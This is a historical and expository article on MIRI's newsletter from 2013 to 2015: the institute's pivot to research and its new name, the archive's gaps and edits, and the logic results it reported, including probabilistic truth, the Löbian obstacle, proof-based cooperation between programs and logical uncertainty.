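# MIRI's newsletter under Luke Muehlhauser, 2013 to mid-2015

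## The institute and its newsletter

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organization in California concerned with the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The "singularity" in the old name is the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and the future becomes hard to foresee. From July 2012 the institute emailed its supporters a monthly newsletter, which it also posted on its blog. Luke Muehlhauser signed it until mid-2015. He had joined as an intern in April 2011 and become executive director that November, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

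The institute's central term was "Friendly AI", meaning highly capable AI whose goals are stable and good for people. Stability mattered because the founders expected such a system to rewrite itself, and its good goals would have to survive the rewriting. The name was deliberately odd. Muehlhauser explained in *MIRI May Newsletter* in 2013 that "Ethical AI" might sound like a subject one could look up in an encyclopedia, and the institute thought nobody yet understood trustworthy AI nearly well enough for that.

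### The sale of the Summit and the new name

For most of its first twelve years the institute was better known for events and online writing than for research. Its main event was the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on emerging technology that began at Stanford in May 2006. Singularity University, a separate organization that taught courses on technology, bought the Summit in December 2012. Muehlhauser told subscribers in MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) that the buyer had first approached the institute in late 2011, but he did not give the price. Most of the proceeds went into a fund reserved for Friendly AI researchers, so daily operations still depended on donors.

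A month earlier, in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser had made the strategic case for shifting to research. The institute had largely spent its time on "movement-building", through the Summit, the discussion site Less Wrong and other programs. It now had enough supporters that it could hire qualified researchers if it had the money. His slogan was "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research." The institute had already moved its work training people to reason more carefully to a spin-off charity, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR).

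The offer for the Summit came about a year before the letter that explained the pivot, so the sale probably did not begin as part of it. But research was already a priority, since the institute's strategic plan of August 2011 put "public-facing research" first and the Summit fourth.

As part of the sale, the institute had agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing it with Singularity University. It announced the name "MIRI" on 30 January 2013. The acronym doesn't indicate what the organization does, but MIRI said market research had shown this to be an advantage. Researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and they warned that an organization's activities can change. MIRI cited the Santa Fe Institute and the Stanford AI Laboratory as examples of suitably general names. It added that "MIRI" is easy to spell and pronounce,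 and that it suited the turn toward technical work.

Muehlhauser repeated these reasons almost word for word in *March Newsletter*. The institute did not disclose in either place how many people it had asked, what it had asked them, or which names it had rejected, so the market research is only a report of what some researchers said. Their second warning has held up well. In 2024 MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority, as Harlan (2024) reported in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, and it did not need another name to do so.

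The newsletter's notes of thanks to departing staff are some independent evidence of the change of direction. Amy Willey, who had organized the last three Summits, left at the end of 2012 because she had moved to Michigan and because of the sale. Michael Anissimov, who had handled the institute's media work, left in January 2013 because of the sale and "major changes" to the communications strategy. In April the executive assistant, Ioven Fables, left because an institute doing technical research no longer needed a full-time one. These departures reduced MIRI's capacity to run events and publicity, consistent with the strategy it published that month, which called for less outreach and more Friendly AI mathematics.

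### How the newsletter worked

In 2004 the institute's executive director, Tyler Emerson, was emailing a bulletin called *The SIAI Voice* every other month (Emerson, 2004). The institute started a new monthly newsletter in July 2012. Muehlhauser counted it among that year's improvements in how the institute ran, along with its first comprehensive donor database.

Each issue went out by email before it appeared on the blog. The July 2012 issue reached the blog only on 6 August, and the web copy of *August 2012 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2012) begins with a note that subscribers had received it earlier in the month. Much later web copies still contain traces of the email, such as the unsubscribe option in the footer of *February 2015 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2015).

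None of the complete issues gives the number of subscribers. The contents suggest that they were above all donors, then volunteers (translators, proofreaders), people close enough to attend a talk, and mathematically trained readers who might one day work for the institute. The emails also circulated beyond the mailing list. On 18 December 2012 John Maloney, evidently a subscriber, posted that month's issue to three Google Groups, a posting whose importance is explained below. The newsletter was too slow for urgent news. Muehlhauser (2013), in *MIRI’s September Newsletter*, advised readers near Boston to follow the blog for details of two coming talks, since the blog would have them long before the next issue.

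Muehlhauser wrote the greeting in the first person and signed it as executive director. The items underneath often refer to him as "Luke Muehlhauser" or "MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser", so colleagues may have drafted some of them. No other writer has a byline in the complete issues.

### A letter and a list

Until October 2013 the newsletter was written as a letter, with a signed greeting followed by full paragraphs on each item. *MIRI's April newsletter* (2013), by Muehlhauser, is a good example, with a greeting and six other items in roughly a thousand words.

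In the greeting he declared that the institute had "finally transformed" itself into a producer of mathematical research, a goal it had held for roughly a decade. He justified the change by arguing that mathematics gets academic attention faster than philosophy or forecasting. As evidence, he wrote that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on the institute's first mathematical result within hours of its appearance as a draft. The comment shows that the draft got noticed, but it is weak evidence that mathematicians would work on the problem, which is the kind of interest an institute needs.

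The first item after the greeting is about a party in San Francisco on 11 April, where about 50 people celebrated the "relaunch". It took place during a workshop that had brought 11 visiting researchers to work with Yudkowsky. One of the visitors, Qiaochu Yuan, gave a short talk on the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty that a system reasoning by proof has in trusting a successor that uses the same proof system. The newsletter outlines the problem in one sentence for readers new to it, covering why an AI should be able to trust its successors, which theorem stands in the way, and where a solution might come from. A longer item then describes the first result and includes a block quotation from Yudkowsky on how the workshop reached it.

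An appeal for volunteer proofreaders follows the mathematics. Muehlhauser called their scarcity the biggest bottleneck in publishing. Several articles were waiting for proofreading, including Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", which appeared in time for the May issue. The next item advertises a pay-what-you-want ebook, *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*.

The item on charity is the most argumentative. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, had proposed a method of adjusting estimates of how much good a donation does. Some readers took it to rule out charities like MIRI in advance, though Karnofsky denied that it did. MIRI had worked with Steven Kaas on a reply. Muehlhauser told his donors that the reply did not settle the disagreement and that Karnofsky had already answered it in two comments. The issue closes with the thanks to Fables.

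Eighteen months later the newsletter looked quite different. In *MIRI's October Newsletter* (2014), Muehlhauser listed three items under "Research Updates". In the first, he wrote that the institute's major project of the previous month had been its technical agenda, an overview of its open research problems, which was "in late draft form" but not ready for release. In the second, he mentioned four new expert interviews and named one, with John Fox on AI safety. In the third, he referred readers to the blog of Nate Soares, a research fellow, for some of the ideas behind the agenda. The surviving text is about a hundred words long and does not describe any of the problems on the agenda.

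In *MIRI's November 2013 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser (2013) told subscribers that he was trying an "ultra-brief" style and asked them to reply with their opinion. He gave no reason for the change. In December he was "still experimenting", and the newsletter kept the brief format after that.

It dropped the long greeting, the abstracts of papers, the extracts from interviews and the monthly profile of a volunteer. The interviews show the difference best. In September 2013 Muehlhauser quoted a paragraph from each of three interviews. In March 2014 he listed nine in one bullet, giving only a name and a topic of a few words for each (Muehlhauser, 2014). He therefore reported more work in the later issue but explained much less of it.

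Much of the earlier content survived in the brief issues. Appeals for money stayed at the top, and the newsletter still carried news of friendly organizations. The first brief issue promoted CFAR's workshops and the Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to skip college. Muehlhauser also still made room for some commentary. An item in MIRI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) describes a new 100-year program at Stanford on the social effects of AI, notes that two of its 18 sample research areas matched MIRI's own subject, and adds that there was no word on when anyone would study them. For his farewell in 2015, Muehlhauser went back to writing a full letter, with the usual headings underneath.

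### Which months had an issue

An issue can be traced for 24 of the 30 months from January 2013 to June 2015, though in some cases only an opening or a fragment remains. The table also includes the last six months of 2012 for comparison.

| Period | Issue found | No issue found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July to December 2012 | July, August, September, November, December | October |
| 2013 | January, March, April, May, July, September to December | February, June, August |
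| 2014 | February to October, December | January, November |
| January to June 2015 | January to April, June | May |

There was probably no issue in February 2013. The March issue covers the new name, the end of the winter fundraiser on 20 January and Anissimov's departure that month, all of which a February issue would have covered. There was probably no June issue either, since in July Muehlhauser (2013) listed June's posts among the work published "since our last newsletter".

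August 2013 is more likely a lost issue. Interviews with the economist James Miller and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy come just after the July newsletter on MIRI's blog, but they are missing from September's list of interviews since the previous issue. An issue in between had presumably announced them. The web address of the August 2014 issue also suggests that an earlier August issue existed, because it ends in a "2", which blog software typically adds when an older post already has the same name.

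There are no such clues for January and November 2014, and the issues, if they existed, could not be found. Whether the May 2015 issue is also missing depends on the date of Muehlhauser's farewell letter. He wrote it after 6 May and described Soares's start as director on 1 June as still to come. By then the web copies were usually dated the first of the month, so the letter is probably the June issue, but it could be the May one.

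The July 2014 entry has the weakest evidence of the 24. It is based on an undated fragment in which MIRI advertised four jobs and Muehlhauser's personal blog. The only evidence that the fragment dates from that month is the numbering of the blog's posts.

### The archive as evidence

The web copies are not exact records of what subscribers received. Somebody must have gone back and replaced the institute's old name in the older issues. The web copy of *September 2012 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2012) has the new name, although it dates from before the institute had sold the Summit or agreed to rename itself. The January 2013 issue, dated 9 January, also greets "friends of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute", three weeks before the institute announced that name. In that issue Muehlhauser could have used the new name early by accident, since by his own account the staff had been getting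 used to "MIRI" for some weeks.

They did not do it thoroughly. In the January copy, the volunteer website still has an address beginning with "singularity". They missed the December 2012 issue altogether, and on the list where MIRI collects its newsletters it still begins "Dear friends of the Singularity Institute". Maloney's posting preserves the email as it arrived in December 2012, and its greeting matches the one on the website, including the sentence about the "biggest shift in our operations" since 2006.

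The replacement seems to have affected more than the blog. An archived copy of the 2004 bulletin lists the institute's email and web addresses at a domain it began using in February 2013. The old name also mistakenly remained in some later material. Brent, a member of an email discussion list, forwarded a MIRI post from January 2014 that still had the heading "The Singularity Institute Blog".

The only demonstrable changes are to names and addresses. There is no sign that anyone changed a figure, a date or a claim about research, but the check is narrow because Maloney's is the only original email from 2012 or 2013 to have turned up. It seems reasonable to rely on the web copies for what Muehlhauser reported, but unwise to cite them for what the institute called itself before 30 January 2013.

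Missing text is a bigger problem than edited text, and it mostly affects the brief format. Many of that format's bullets consisted of links, and stored copies often omit these bullets. The stored copy of *MIRI's June 2014 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2014) has three headings with nothing under them. But the blog's page for 1 June (MIRI, 2014), which shows the newsletter's opening lines, has a bullet under the first heading announcing two new papers, one accepted for a workshop at a major AI conference. An empty heading in one of these copies therefore doesn't show that the institute had nothing to report.

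The newsletter continued after Muehlhauser's time as director, with Rob Bensinger as its next writer. It paused in July 2022 and resumed in April 2024, according to Harlan. Longterm Wiki's *MIRI Blog (Machine Intelligence Research Institute)* has a March 2026 copy of MIRI's blog page, with newsletter number 125, dated 19 March 2026, at the top.

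## How the newsletter reported the workshops and their mathematics

Most of the mathematics in the newsletter came from seven workshops MIRI held between November 2012 and May 2014. Timelines has dates for the first four, but only the month of the fifth is clear. MIRI (2013) and MIRI (2014) announced the last two in advance.

| Workshop | Dates | Participants and subjects, where known |
| --- | --- | --- |
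| 1st | 11–18 November 2012 | Yudkowsky and three others; probability and self-reference |
| 2nd | 3–24 April 2013 | Yudkowsky and 11 visitors; the Löbian obstacle, cooperation between programs |
| 3rd | 8–14 July 2013 | Logical uncertainty, among other subjects |
| 4th | 7–13 September 2013 | |
| 5th | November 2013 | |
| 6th | 14–20 December 2013 | Löbian obstacle and probabilistic logic; Nate Ackerman of Harvard and the mathematician John Baez expected |
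| 7th | 3–11 May 2014 | Decision theory and tiling agents; veterans of earlier workshops only |

MIRI may have limited the last one to veterans because newcomers had found it hard to contribute.

### Probability in place of truth

The newsletter followed one result from the first workshop for months. Muehlhauser first told subscribers about it in March 2013. MIRI posted the draft paper on 22 March, in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), and the April issue linked to a later version titled "Definability of 'Truth' in Probabilistic Logic". MIRI (2013) listed the workshop's participants as Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. Christiano arrived with the central idea. In a passage that Muehlhauser quoted in the April issue, Yudkowsky recalled that the group then proved that one version after another could not work,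 until they had one that might.

The paper starts from a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1936. A formal language rich enough to describe its own sentences cannot contain a predicate "True" that applies to exactly the true ones. If it did, one could construct a sentence G equivalent to "G is not true", and G would be true exactly when it was not. Logicians usually respond by discussing truth in a separate, richer language, or by letting sentences like G be neither true nor false. Christiano and his coauthors found the second approach unsatisfying because the language then has no test for which sentences are neither true nor false, and no limit on how many there are.

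They replaced truth with probability. Write P(φ) for the probability that a system gives to a sentence φ. The probabilities have to be coherent, so that a tautology gets 1 and P(φ) always equals P(φ and ψ) plus P(φ and not ψ). The authors then add a symbol to the language, so that the system can also make statements about its own probabilities. Write P('φ') for the system's own name for the number P(φ). The reflection principle is that, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

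if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

If one of the system's own probabilities lies strictly between two limits, the system is certain that it does, however close together the limits are, but the system need not know the exact value.

A variant of the liar sentence shows why this helps. Let G be equivalent to "the probability of G is below 0.3". If the system gave G a probability below 0.3, it would be certain of that, and therefore of G, so the probability would be 1. If it gave G a probability above 0.3, it would be certain that G is false, so the probability would be 0. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.3. The system cannot be certain of this, since it would then be certain that G is false. It is certain only that the probability is between 0.299 and 0.301, or within any narrower interval around 0.3. It gives a 30% chance to the probability being slightly below 0.3 and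 a 70% chance to its being 0.3 or slightly above. These beliefs are consistent, and the same reasoning works for any threshold between 0 and 1.

The principle can hold in only one direction. Let G be equivalent to "the probability of G is below 1". If that probability were below 1, the principle would make the system certain of G, so the probability must be 1. The system is then certain that the probability is below 1, which is false. The converse would require the system's certainties about its own probabilities to be true, so adding it would produce a contradiction. Without the converse, the system only has a false belief, and the error is smaller than any positive fraction.

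The proof that such probabilities exist uses a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Given a rule that assigns a set of points to each point, the theorem guarantees, under certain conditions, that some point belongs to its own set. Here each point is a complete assignment of probabilities to sentences. The set for an assignment A contains every assignment that is certain of all true interval statements about A. If A belongs to its own set, it is therefore certain of all true interval statements about itself, as the reflection principle requires.

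The conditions are fairly easy to check. The sets are never empty, because we can interpret the new symbol as the given assignment and give probability 1 to whatever is then true. They are convex, because a mixture of two assignments that both give a statement probability 1 also gives it probability 1. The theorem also requires the rule to respect limits, which it does because the intervals are open. If a probability is strictly between a and b, so is every probability close enough to it, whereas a statement of its exact value can become false after the slightest change. The proof doesn't provide a way to compute the probabilities.

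The April newsletter's word "loophole" is fair if read narrowly. Tarski's theorem still holds. The language still has no truth predicate, but it has an additional symbol for probability, which nobody had shown how to define in the original language. Muehlhauser had gone further in March, when he wrote that the result was apparently "the first definition of truth" expressive enough for reflective reasoning.

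Muehlhauser was less careful about set theory in the March issue. He reported as an established result that the framework allowed a set theory with "unrestricted comprehension", in which any condition defines a set, and that this theory could still formalize ordinary mathematics. But this part of the work was at a much earlier stage, and its developers thought it could easily fail. Later that month MIRI called a paper on it "forthcoming", but none of the six 2013 research papers that MIRI (2013) listed in the July newsletter was about it.

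Mathematicians looked at the draft. One early reader noticed that the main theorem was trivial as printed, because it covered only sentences without the new symbol. The proof established the stronger, intended statement, and the authors corrected the misprint. Muehlhauser linked to Timothy Gowers's comment but didn't quote it, so the newsletter doesn't show whether it was praise, a question or an objection. Baez's response is better evidence of real interest. He discussed the draft publicly, and by July MIRI expected him at the December workshop.

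### The Löbian obstacle

MIRI wanted this logic because of a problem about self-modification that comes from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Let T be a proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let □φ be the statement that T has a proof of φ. Löb's theorem is that if T proves "□φ implies φ", then T proves φ. So T can prove that its own proofs of a sentence are reliable only when it can already prove the sentence.

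Löb's theorem has a short proof from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "□φ implies φ", and add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged system proves that T has no proof of φ, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must then be inconsistent. The added assumption therefore contradicts T, so T proves φ.

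Now take an agent that acts only when it can prove in T that the action serves its goal. It is considering whether to build a successor that has the same goal and follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because a more intelligent successor will do things that the agent cannot foresee. It has to argue in general terms:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is good.
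2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will be good.

The second step requires "□φ implies φ" for every φ of the form "this action is good". By Löb's theorem, a system that proved all of these implications would also prove that every action is good, including disastrous ones. A consistent T cannot do this, so the agent can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It has the same difficulty approving its own unmodified code for tomorrow.

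The agent could use a stronger system, T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, and then approve a successor that uses T. But that successor could approve only a successor that uses a system weaker than T, and so on. An agent that started with a hundred such assumptions would lose one in each generation, and its hundredth descendant could not approve any successor by this argument. An AI that rewrote itself often would therefore rely on weaker and weaker mathematical systems.

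Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out the problem in "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle" (2013). According to its announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they refined the work at the first two workshops. They found technical ways around the obstacle, one of which uses an endless descending sequence of proof systems, so there is always another to trust. They did not regard this as a real solution. The abstract, which the July newsletter quoted in full, says the underlying puzzles are "only partially addressed", the extension to agents that reason with probabilities is "very crude", and the problem of finding a basic decision rule for such agents "remains open".

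The two issues don't contradict each other, since the April one said only that the loophole "may lead to a solution". But the July paper used methods from ordinary logic, and the newsletter did not update subscribers on the April idea.

Yudkowsky's brief 2013 note "The Procrastination Paradox" describes an agent that has to make sure someone presses a button eventually, no matter when. If the agent fully trusts its successor to get the button pressed, it can safely leave the button alone. The successor reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses it. Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, showed in 2014 that a version of this paradox also affects the probabilistic reflection principle. Avoiding Löb's theorem was therefore not enough, because an agent can also trust its successors too much.

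### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem was more helpful in the other logic paper in the July issue. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the players are programs that can read each other's source code, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is safe from exploitation, but it defects if the other program's code has even one added comment. Programs that simulate each other can run forever.

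Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each is waiting for a proof about the other, so mutual defection looks at least as likely as cooperation. In fact they cooperate. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B "the second FairBot cooperates". The argument then goes as follows:

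1. From the programs' code, □A implies B, and □B implies A.
2. A proof of "A and B" provides a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. So □(A and B) implies (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable.

Each program finds the proof and cooperates. The two programs need not have the same code or even use the same proof system. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that arithmetic proves only truths.

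FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could defect at no risk. The paper's PrudentBot corrects this by also requiring a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It must look for that proof in a slightly stronger system, which assumes that arithmetic is consistent. Without that assumption, one can't rule out that FairBot finds a bogus proof and cooperates with the defector.

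The July newsletter credited Patrick LaVictoire, a MIRI research associate, and several others with "some progress" at the April workshop. This modest claim leaves out that Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that FairBot cooperates with itself, as Bárász and colleagues acknowledged. The order of authors also varied. The newsletter put LaVictoire first, the January 2014 version of the paper begins with Bárász, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) mentions a workshop version at the 2014 AAAI conference with yet another order. That version is probably the workshop paper that the June 2014 issue announced.

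### Uncertainty about logical facts

FairBot either finds a proof or does not. An agent with less time might want to conclude that its opponent will probably cooperate, even though the answer follows from the opponent's code. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic settles but the reasoner has not worked out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of pi. Someone who hasn't computed the digit might reasonably assign a 10% chance that it is a 7.

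Under standard probability theory, an ideal reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first, and every true statement of arithmetic follows from "1 + 1 = 2" together with the axioms.

Abram Demski, who took part in the July 2013 workshop, had proposed a prior over logical theories in 2012. To build a theory, one draws sentences at random, with short ones more likely, and adds each unless it contradicts those already added. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the finished theory contains it. A computer can approximate these probabilities, discarding theories as it finds contradictions in them.

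The prior deals badly with universal statements. Goldbach's conjecture, unproved at the time, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. However many even numbers one checks, "there is a counterexample" remains consistent with the results. The random process therefore always has some fixed chance of drawing that sentence first, so the probability of the conjecture never gets close to 1.

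The July workshop spent about a day on the paper and on possible repairs. Demski wanted the probabilities to approach 1 for every true statement of the simplest universal kind, "every number passes this test", where a computer can carry out the test. Will Sawin proved that any coherent distribution that does this, and that a computer can approximate, will give probability 0 to some true statements of the next kind up, "for every number there is another number such that...". A reasoner using such a distribution would therefore be completely certain of some falsehoods. Herreshoff suggested drawing only the simplest universal statements, but the theory might then leave more complicated questions undecided.

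Sawin and Demski wrote up the theorem in 2013. Their report and Yudkowsky's note on procrastination were probably among the seven reports that MIRI released after the December workshop, some of which built on work from July and November. The January 2014 issue was the natural place to tell subscribers about them, but it is one of the issues that could not be found.

### The problems since 2014

Work on logical uncertainty had the clearest success. In May 2016 MIRI (2016) reported two papers that split the problem into two subproblems, and in October the newsletter's "big announcement" was "Logical Induction", which dealt with both together. Garrabrant and colleagues treated a reasoner's probabilities as prices on a stock market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Meanwhile, a slow process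 proves more and more theorems.

The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limited tolerance for losses can make unlimited profits from its prices. Suppose the reasoner kept selling shares for 5 cents that each pay $1 if a particular distant digit of pi is a 7. About a tenth of the shares would pay out, so a trader could make unlimited profits by buying every one. The prices must therefore settle near 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits.

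The paper contains an algorithm that meets this standard, something the 2013 work on reflection did not have. The algorithm also handles the earlier worked example, since the price of sentences of the form "today's price of this sentence is below 30 cents" approaches 30 cents. Logical inductors also come to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones. For universal statements, the paper requires that a good reasoner not become certain of anything it cannot prove. It therefore gives up what Demski had wanted in July 2013, and Sawin's theorem suggests that this was the right choice.

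They openly acknowledged that the algorithm is impractical. It uses resources inefficiently, most of its guarantees apply only in the long run, and it does not make decisions. Specialists still regard it highly. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty, while Levine (2026) more cautiously describes it as "one answer" in *Math for AI safety*.

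Later research has also built on the work on cooperation. The original proofs set no limit on how long the programs could search. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extended the result to programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length, as long as that length is great enough. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues checked cooperation of this kind in the proof assistant Lean. They also settled an open question about what happens when a program that defects unless it can prove cooperation meets one that cooperates unless it can prove defection. Levine lists the search length needed in a specific proof system as a question that is still open.

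Tiling has made the least progress. Researchers still treat the Löbian obstacle as a constraint, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites it as ruling out full certification of a successor, with the 2013 probabilistic logic as a partial workaround. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) instead studied agents that maximize expected utility and do not need proofs. They cite Stuart Armstrong's 2013 remark that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. This gives some support to the hope in the April newsletter that probability would help, though not to the particular logic behind that hope.

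Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its entire policy, a response to every possible observation, in one step. If only its outward behavior affects the outcome, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because an unmodified policy with the same behavior does equally well. They found this unsatisfying because such an agent never has to trust a later decision. For an agent that makes its decisions one at a time, they had to assume that its separate choices never work against each other, which is close to assuming the trust they wanted to explain. They describe their results as sketches and write that such theorems "have a long way to go" before they can offer much practical advice.

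## Expert interviews, forecasting essays and contact with academics

The newsletter presented interviews and essays as research, along with mathematics. In the October 2013 issue, Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI published much of its research directly on its blog, and he gave interviews and essays as examples. They dealt with questions that the workshops did not cover, such as when AI would arrive and what other fields knew about making complicated systems safe.

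### Interviews with experts

MIRI published 19 conversations in 2013 and 56 in 2014, according to a 2017 tally. MIRI counted 54 interviews in its own review of 2014, so the tally may include a couple of strategy discussions that MIRI posted in a similar form. The 2014 number is a little misleading, because MIRI had begun nearly all of those interviews in 2013 or early 2014. Midway through 2014 it made interviews a lower priority, citing "apparent diminishing returns". It did not explain how it judged the returns, but it was trying to put more staff time into recruiting researchers that year.

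The March 2014 issue shows the range of the interviews. Muehlhauser listed one with Bob Constable on "correct-by-construction" programming, in which a programmer develops code together with a proof that it meets its specification. He also listed interviews with David Cook on the checks a simulation should pass before anyone relies on it, John Ridgway on safety-critical systems, and Armando Tacchella on safety in future AI systems. Another five interviews covered subjects as different as space colonization and computational social choice, which treats voting and other group decisions as computational problems. Earlier, Paul Rosenbloom had discussed Sigma, his new cognitive architecture (a general design for a thinking system).

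Four of the nine interviews in that issue were about getting a system to do what it should. Muehlhauser seems to have chosen many of the experts, whether or not they had views on AI, because people building a trustworthy AI might need their specialty.

Muehlhauser wrote questions for each interviewee. He opened his 2013 interview with Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at MIT, by citing three of Aaronson's works and one of his courses, then asked why Aaronson was so interested in philosophy and what its social value was. Aaronson replied that the better question was why anyone would be interested in anything else. His own answer was that people usually make progress on the biggest questions by breaking off smaller ones they can attack with mathematics or observation. He said the smaller questions turn out to be larger than they looked, and some of them have answers. He added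 that results such as Gödel's theorems had repeatedly changed the terms of philosophical debate, which philosophical discussion itself had rarely done.

This answer is a good argument for the way MIRI was working, though the institute learned nothing about AI from it. Yudkowsky defended work on the Löbian obstacle on similar grounds that October. He valued the problem because it was precise enough for other people to start working on. According to the transcript MIRI published, he did not think it was a big obstacle to building AI, and he thought it might never come up.

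### When AI would arrive

Muehlhauser wrote MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013) after a burst of forecasts in the press. Kevin Drum of *Mother Jones* expected AI as smart as humans by 2040, and writers at *Forbes* and *The Economist* roughly agreed.

The May newsletter quoted Muehlhauser's conclusion that it was unreasonable to be 70% confident either that AI was less than 30 years away or that it was more than 100 years away. He wrote that this constrained his forecast "quite a lot", though he admitted that he had not given his reasoning in detail.

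The limits are looser than that suggests. They require a probability of more than 30% that AI arrives after 2043, and of more than 30% that it arrives before 2113. Someone who put 65% on arrival before 2043 would satisfy both, as would someone who put 65% on arrival after 2113. The limits rule out high confidence in an early or late arrival, but they don't determine which half of the century to plan for.

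There was good reason for caution. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the experts contradicted each other. In surveys of AI researchers from about the same time, summarized in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, the median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance of human-level AI and 2040 for a 50% chance, both within Muehlhauser's limits.

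Muehlhauser also proposed four ways to reduce the uncertainty: put numbers on forecasts, combine many people's forecasts, name in advance the events that would show AI was near, and break the question into parts. He had joined a forecasting program at George Mason University that used the first two, and he invited subscribers to do the same. After leaving MIRI, he wrote a study on the subject for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker. He argued that it is probably easier to forecast what machines will be able to do than how they will do it, because the economic incentives for capabilities are stronger.

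The largest publication in the May 2013 issue was "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", a 91-page paper in which Yudkowsky asked what returns a mind gets when it uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. In a simple model, each unit of improvement makes k further units possible, so the total gain is 1 + k + k² and so on. This total levels off at 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1, and grows without limit otherwise. Yudkowsky proposed that each side in the debate write down its curve for these returns and say which curves the historical record, from human evolution to chess programs, had already ruled out. He described this as a next step and left many of the questions open.

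### What a proof can guarantee

The October 2013 issue promoted MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). Critics often accused Yudkowsky of wanting a "provably friendly" AI, wrongly assuming he thought a proof could guarantee good behavior. The essay answers them with examples from cryptography, where "provably secure" systems have repeatedly failed.

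In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption system could also factor a large number into primes. One weakness of such a proof is that nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Another is that the formal definition of security may leave out something an attacker can do. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that Rabin's system was vulnerable if an attacker could trick the user into decrypting a chosen message.

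Rabin's system encrypts a message by squaring it and keeping the remainder on division by n. The attacker picks a random number r, encrypts it, and gets the user to decrypt the result. The user returns a number s whose square leaves the same remainder as the square of r. About half the time s is neither r nor −r, and then r − s shares a prime factor with n, which the attacker can quickly find. Rabin had proved that a method of decrypting would yield the factors, and in this attack the user does the decrypting.

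Other attackers have exploited error messages or measured the power a computer uses. A proof can also be wrong. In 2007 a team published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof. Two years later other researchers broke the scheme, because the proof contained an error.

MIRI concluded that nobody could be certain that a formal definition of friendliness included everything people care about, or that the reasoning based on it had no mistakes. It expected this definition to be harder to get right than those in cryptography, because it depends on philosophy. MIRI thought proofs would give more confidence than the alternatives, but not certainty. It did not expect to verify a whole AI, and suggested that proofs might cover only the top layer of control.

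The newsletter repeated the essay's slogan that an AI MIRI had proved correct "might work" and one it hadn't proved correct "definitely won't work". The examples support the first claim well, but the essay doesn't argue that no other method could be enough, which the second claim requires.

Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the misunderstanding. The essay originally reported that a search had found no instance of him using the phrase "provably friendly". A year later MIRI added passages that a reader had found, including one from 2008 in which he wrote of "provably correct Friendly AI". It also added a 2005 message that gave his actual reason for wanting proofs. If a proof system is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, whereas independent risks accumulate. An AI that rewrote itself ten thousand times, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal error each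 time, would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving them all.

Interest in proofs has continued outside MIRI. Dalrymple (2023) proposed a program for the British research agency ARIA in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, which would combine proofs with scientific models of the world. The hardest problem is still the specification. One objection in the debate over *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* was that proving software harmless to the rest of the world requires first listing every way it might do harm.

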